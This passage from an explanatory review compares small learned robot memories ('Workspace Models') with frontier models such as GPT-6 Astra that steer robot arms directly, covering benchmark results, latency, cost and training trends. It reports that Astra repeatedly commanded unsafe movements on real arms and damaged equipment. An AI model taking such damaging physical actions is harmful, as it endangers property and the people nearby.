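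The benchmark would also leave out conditions that some of the designs were made for. Its longest task allows 2,160 steps, or 3.6 minutes, compared with eight minutes for HALO's stove task and fifteen for MEM's kitchen task. The demonstrations all come from automated controllers and all succeed, with few examples of recovering from a mistake. A written summary that ignores failed grasps might therefore show its advantage only in the robot's own attempts, and only if the arm can recover from a failed grasp.

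## Is a small memory still needed if frontier models can steer robots directly?

Most of the memories compared so far serve a policy trained to control a robot. Since September 2026, several teams have instead tried letting a general-purpose frontier model choose each movement of the arm and keep its own record of what has happened. If such a model were fast and cheap enough, a robot would hardly need a separate memory network. For now, it typically takes 20 or 30 seconds to make each decision.

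### A harness without the large model

A harness is the software that connects a general-purpose model to a robot. It passes on instructions and camera images, keeps a record of the attempt, and turns the model's answers into movements. Dashora and colleagues call the Workspace Model a "latent harness". It performs one of the harness's functions, selecting which parts of the past are relevant, without needing the large model while the robot acts.

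The team argues that a small memory is still needed because reasoning models take longer to answer as they improve, which makes them a poor fit for quick or precise movements. Dashora made the same point to Shipps.

The general idea is amortization, which means paying a large cost once so that every later use is cheap. If the preparation costs F, an attempt with the large model costs b, and an attempt with the small one costs s, the preparation pays off after

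n = F / (b − s)

attempts. For CubeDrop, we can estimate this in VLM queries. Labelling all the demonstrations takes roughly 152,000, and a robot that asked the event question equally often while working would make 160 in a 40-second attempt. The labels would therefore pay for themselves after about 950 attempts, or less than eleven hours of continuous work. This treats all queries as equally expensive and leaves out the cost of training the small networks. Still, it shows that amortization suits a robot that repeats one job all day much better than one that gets a new job every hour.

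The idea also applies to software agents. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) reports that switching on a model's reasoning mode multiplied its output per task by three to five, an increase that recurs with every task. Its remedy is to have a coding agent study a few dozen recorded tasks and write a page or two of rules, which the model then uses with reasoning switched off. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) describes a robot policy that learned to match the internal features of a much larger model that predicts the future. The policy runs as fast as before, and the gains were modest but consistent.

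### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

The best-known result on the other side comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026). *An Unexpected Robot Policy* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without fine-tuning it for robots, on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded in 22.48 percent of its attempts, with 50 attempts per task, and ranked first, ahead of 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, averaged 19.34 percent.

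At each turn, Astra receives images from three cameras, the positions of both hands, and the number of time steps left. It outputs numerical values for the target position, orientation and gripper opening of one or both hands. Conventional software with no learned parts plans the path. Astra gets its next images only when the arms have finished moving, and it can take up to 100 turns per attempt.

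Astra also received text that the trained policies did not. For each task, the team supplied a description and a list of scoring stages from the RoboDojo wiki. They also gave general advice, such as using an idle wrist camera to inspect the work area. The text didn't specify the movements, but the team didn't rerun the trained policies with it, so a three-point lead is weak evidence of which is better overall.

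The differences between categories are much larger. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00 | 2.08 |
| Generalization | 30.50 | 10.95 |
| Memory | 38.67 | 47.44 |
| Long tasks | 8.25 | 19.50 |
| Precision | 4.00 | 16.75 |
| Average | 22.48 | 19.34 |

Astra did best on tasks where the robot had to understand an instruction but could carry it out a little clumsily. It arranged number blocks and solved written equations that nearly all the trained policies failed on. On precision tasks, it often seemed to understand what to do but lifted an object to the wrong height or approached it at the wrong angle. When building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

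The memory result is harder to interpret because the harness kept images from only the last two turns. For anything older, Astra had to rely on text, including its own notes. The score therefore measures a mostly written memory, and Astra might have scored higher if the harness had kept more images.

Moving objects were difficult too. In one task, the robot has to pick an item off a conveyor belt. No new images arrive during a movement, so Astra has to aim at where the item will be. Astra scored 4 points out of 100, but the four strongest trained policies scored 0. Astra's average for the memory category implies that it scored about 62 on another conveyor task, where DM0.5 scored 70.7.

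The older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88 percent of attempts with the same tools and text. Astra's success rate is about 25 times as high, so a list of what frontier models can't do may be out of date within months.

Zhang and colleagues stopped testing Astra on real robot arms because it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. One of the 33 trials they kept was a full success. These trials are a selected sample, but the results are still a good reason not to assume from the simulated ranking that Astra is ready for use.

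### When the model keeps the whole history

A test of memory gives stronger evidence against Workspace Models than RoboDojo does. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) gave Astra the 16 memory tasks of RoboMME, the benchmark that Dai and colleagues built. The harness kept the full history of each attempt, giving Astra a frame for every 0.15 seconds so far and all its earlier answers. Astra succeeded in 92.1 percent of 800 attempts, while the best trained policy on the benchmark's leaderboard reached 60.8 percent. On the task most like CubeDrop, putting a given number of cubes into a bin, it succeeded in 98 percent.

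Dashora and colleagues' Diffusion Policy failed every time when it received its full history, but Astra did not. A likely reason is that the Diffusion Policy learned from a few hundred demonstrations, where it could pick up cues that held only in those recordings. Astra's developers may have trained it on many kinds of data, but nobody trained it to imitate these demonstrations. If so, a long history mainly harms policies that learn from little data, which fits what Torne and colleagues found with MEM.

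The experiment doesn't show whether Astra relied on the old images or on its own descriptions of them. The team also adjusted the prompt after seeing results on the test episodes. In an earlier run, Astra failed all 50 attempts at one task because it confused left and right in an image from a camera facing the robot. The team fixed this by adding a sentence to the prompt.

Timing remained a weakness. In one task, the robot has to press a button at the moment a sliding cube reaches its target for, say, the second time. Astra succeeded in 54 percent of attempts. In about half the failures it pressed too late, and in the rest it touched the button by accident while moving into position.

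These results also depend on the simulator pausing during each call. Calls took 18.3 seconds on average, and an attempt needed an average of 9.5 calls, so a real robot would have stood still for nearly three minutes per attempt. Each attempt cost about $0.39.

### Can a better harness hide the delay?

Other measurements also show that Astra is slow. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) compared it with the trained policy π0.5 on 74 matched tasks. The median decision took 31.9 seconds for Astra and 0.11 seconds for π0.5, while a Workspace Model plans in about 0.05 seconds. One decision by Astra usually moves the arm further than one action chunk from π0.5, so these figures exaggerate the difference between them in total time. But according to *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), a RoboDojo attempt with Astra still takes 28 minutes on average, more than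 ten times as long as with a family of trained policies.

Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Embo-Harness*, looked for a better way to connect Astra to a robot. They changed one part of the harness at a time and ran each version 60 times on simulated tasks from RoboLab. The success rate rose from 43.3 to 90.0 percent, and much of the gain came from larger images. A run still took 10.5 minutes.

They also tried having Astra plan its next movement while the arm was finishing the last one, as the VLASH technique does to remove pauses from trained policies. Astra was poor at anticipating where the arm would be by then. It succeeded in four fewer runs out of 60, and the runs took 12.5 minutes instead of 10.5, presumably because it had to correct more mistakes.

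Letting Astra hand over to a trained policy at any point cut the time to 4.4 minutes, but success dropped to 58.3 percent because Astra relied on the policy too often. The highest success rate, 96.7 percent, came from having the policy propose each action and Astra correct it. That took 14.8 minutes and succeeded in four more runs than Astra alone.

### The Bitter Lesson

A small memory may not be needed for long. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing amounts of computing eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. A Workspace Model builds in some human knowledge, since a person decides for each task which events the robot should remember.

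*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the bitter lesson is starting to apply to robots. The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control of a real two-armed robot. The six tasks came from RoboDojo and included stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Some models ran at several settings for reasoning effort and service speed, for a total of fifteen configurations. Each configuration had 20 trials per task.

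A model could command at most 40 movements per trial. The team chose this limit because a robot that needs hundreds of movements for a simple job isn't much use. Software also limited how far an arm could travel in one movement. GPT-6 Astra graded the trials from video and gave partial credit. For example, a robot that put two of the three objects in the safe scored 50 percent.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4 percent. The score mostly reflects tasks left half done. The models usually identified the right next step, but they used up their allowed movements or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table. The stronger models were better at detecting and correcting for the faults of a real arm, such as sagging under its own weight.

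Leet and colleagues base their argument on how fast the records improved between July and October 2026:

| Measure | First record | Latest record | Fitted trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | – | 48.4% | Doubles every 53.9 days |
| Stages completed per hour | 12.4 | 54.4 | Doubles every 45.4 days |
| Cost per completed stage | $2.36 | $0.38 | Halves every 23.2 days |

If this continues, they write, general-purpose models may become competitive with specialised robot policies in performance, time and cost.

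The score can double only once more before it reaches the maximum, so its trend can't continue in this form. The speed trend rests on four record-setting configurations and the cost trend on three, and the team calls both exploratory. No model holds all the records. The fastest configuration, a version of Astra, completed a stage every 1.1 minutes but cost $4.51 per stage, while the cheapest took more than four minutes per stage. The study didn't include a trained policy, so it measures how fast frontier models are improving but not how far they are from matching one.

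These results partly support Dashora and colleagues' claim that better reasoning brings longer delays. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score and was the slowest, at 7.1 stages per hour. It took so long to answer that an arm sometimes overheated from holding its position. But the fastest models also scored well, and they were several times faster than the best models from two months before.

### Vedder's forecast

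Kyle Vedder, who also worked on MEM, draws a different conclusion from the Bitter Lesson in the November 2026 essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. Vedder expects robot learning to follow the path of language models, with imitation learning on a very large scale followed by reinforcement learning in simulation.

Vedder starts with early chatbots, which were trained by imitation. Learning to predict human text rewarded confident guesses, and the chatbots treated their own earlier mistakes as evidence. He identifies this as causal confusion, the same fault that de Haan and colleagues found in driving policies. Reinforcement learning scores a whole attempt by its outcome. A model that acts on a false assumption and can't correct itself gets a low score, so training removes the habit without anyone identifying the faulty step. Vedder thinks robots also need reinforcement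 learning, in simulations built from real scenes. Robotics has no equivalent of the internet to learn from, and he regards getting reinforcement learning to work as the field's last big research problem.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious challenge to Workspace Models than a slow frontier model is. A policy trained this way could be small enough to run quickly, and it could receive its full history with less risk. For example, if a CubeDrop policy had learned to press the button after a fixed time, reinforcement learning would correct it, because pressing at that time would fail whenever the policy had missed a grasp. A person and a VLM would then have less reason to decide in advance what the policy may remember.

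So far, though, the case rests mainly on an analogy with language models, and Vedder says robotics is short of data. A robot trained this way would still need some record of the past. Reinforcement learning could just as well train a compact record, and Dashora and colleagues propose using it to improve theirs.

Vedder attributes Astra's success to its pretraining, which he says OpenAI did on first-person videos of people and recordings of people steering robots. Jedlicki and colleagues treat its training data as unknown. If Vedder is right, Astra had plenty of training relevant to robots, though none on these benchmarks, and its results are evidence for his approach.

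### What faster models would change

Suppose a frontier model could do a 40-second job in ten decisions. At 18.3 seconds each, the robot would spend three minutes waiting. To cut this to four seconds, the model would have to answer in 0.4 seconds, about 46 times faster. If answers sped up as fast as Leet and colleagues' completion record improved, that would take about eight months. This is a very loose estimate, because their measure includes the time the arm spends moving and also improves when a model wastes fewer movements. But it suggests that for slow jobs with objects that lie still, speed could become a weaker reason to keep a small memory within a year or two.

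Cost would weaken more slowly as a reason to use a small memory if the robot works all day. At $0.39 per attempt, a thousand attempts a day would cost $390, whereas a Workspace Model needs no paid queries once its labels are done. Prices are falling fast, but the small model already costs almost nothing to run.

A frontier model also runs on a company's servers, so a robot that relies on one loses its memory and control when the connection drops. The Workspace Model is small enough to run on the robot. Smaller general-purpose models may eventually fit there too, but they would use power and computing that the robot needs for other tasks.

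Fine control is the third problem that speed alone wouldn't fix. Du and colleagues had Astra state the goal of each movement, then classified its failures. It almost never picked the wrong object. Three in five of its failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, usually because the hand was slightly misaligned. It often recovered by trying again, and half of its successful attempts included at least one failed movement. But when the problem was lining up one part with another, it recovered only about a third of the time.

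This is a reason to keep a fast trained policy, but not necessarily a small memory. A frontier model could remember what has happened and give occasional instructions, while a trained policy without a memory moves the robot. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination on four real tasks. It succeeded in 52 of 80 attempts, compared with 41 for the trained policy alone. It also took 40 to 60 percent less time than Astra alone, though folding a cloth still took 16 minutes.

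A frontier model that steers the robot directly is probably the Workspace Model's strongest competitor. The small memory is better when the right movement depends on something that happened since the large model's last instruction, or when the robot repeats one job often enough to justify the labelling. For a one-off job, a frontier model that needs no demonstrations is already more practical, provided that delays are acceptable and the robot can't do any damage.

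### Better models, better labels

Progress in frontier models would also help Workspace Models, because the large model's speed hardly matters during labelling. A stronger model could study a whole recording instead of single frames, and the RoboMME experiments suggest that it would use the extra frames well. Jedlicki and colleagues gave Astra ten times as many frames on five tasks, in a version where it only chose skills for the simulator to carry out. Its successes rose from 159 to 239 out of 250. With the same change, the older GPT-4o went from 32 to 37.

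A stronger model could also answer better questions than whether the gripper is above the bowl. Du and colleagues use labels that record whether a movement achieved its purpose and, if not, what went wrong. They fine-tuned an open model on Astra's labels for 12,844 movements. It correctly names the cause of a failure 74 percent of the time, up from 33 percent, and costs less than a thirtieth as much to run as Astra. This is another use of amortization, for judging movements instead of remembering them.

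The labelling model would still need to be given the purpose of each movement. Astra agreed with human judges about whether a movement had succeeded 79 percent of the time when it was given the purpose, and 25 percent of the time when it wasn't, mostly because it then gave no verdict. Recorded demonstrations don't include the purpose of each movement, so a person or another model would have to supply it.

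Frontier models can also supply demonstrations. Kim and colleagues trained one set of policies on 40 human demonstrations per task and another on 20 human demonstrations plus 20 produced by Astra. Each set succeeded in 41 of 80 attempts. Astra could take tens of minutes to produce a demonstration, but it got faster as successful examples accumulated.

This could eventually weaken the case for small memories. Dashora and colleagues argue for them partly because demonstrations are scarce, and that scarcity also seems to make long histories harmful, as Sobol Mark and colleagues' mug task suggested. If frontier models made demonstrations plentiful, including ones that show how to recover from a mistake, a fast policy might be able to learn from its whole history without anyone marking which parts matter.
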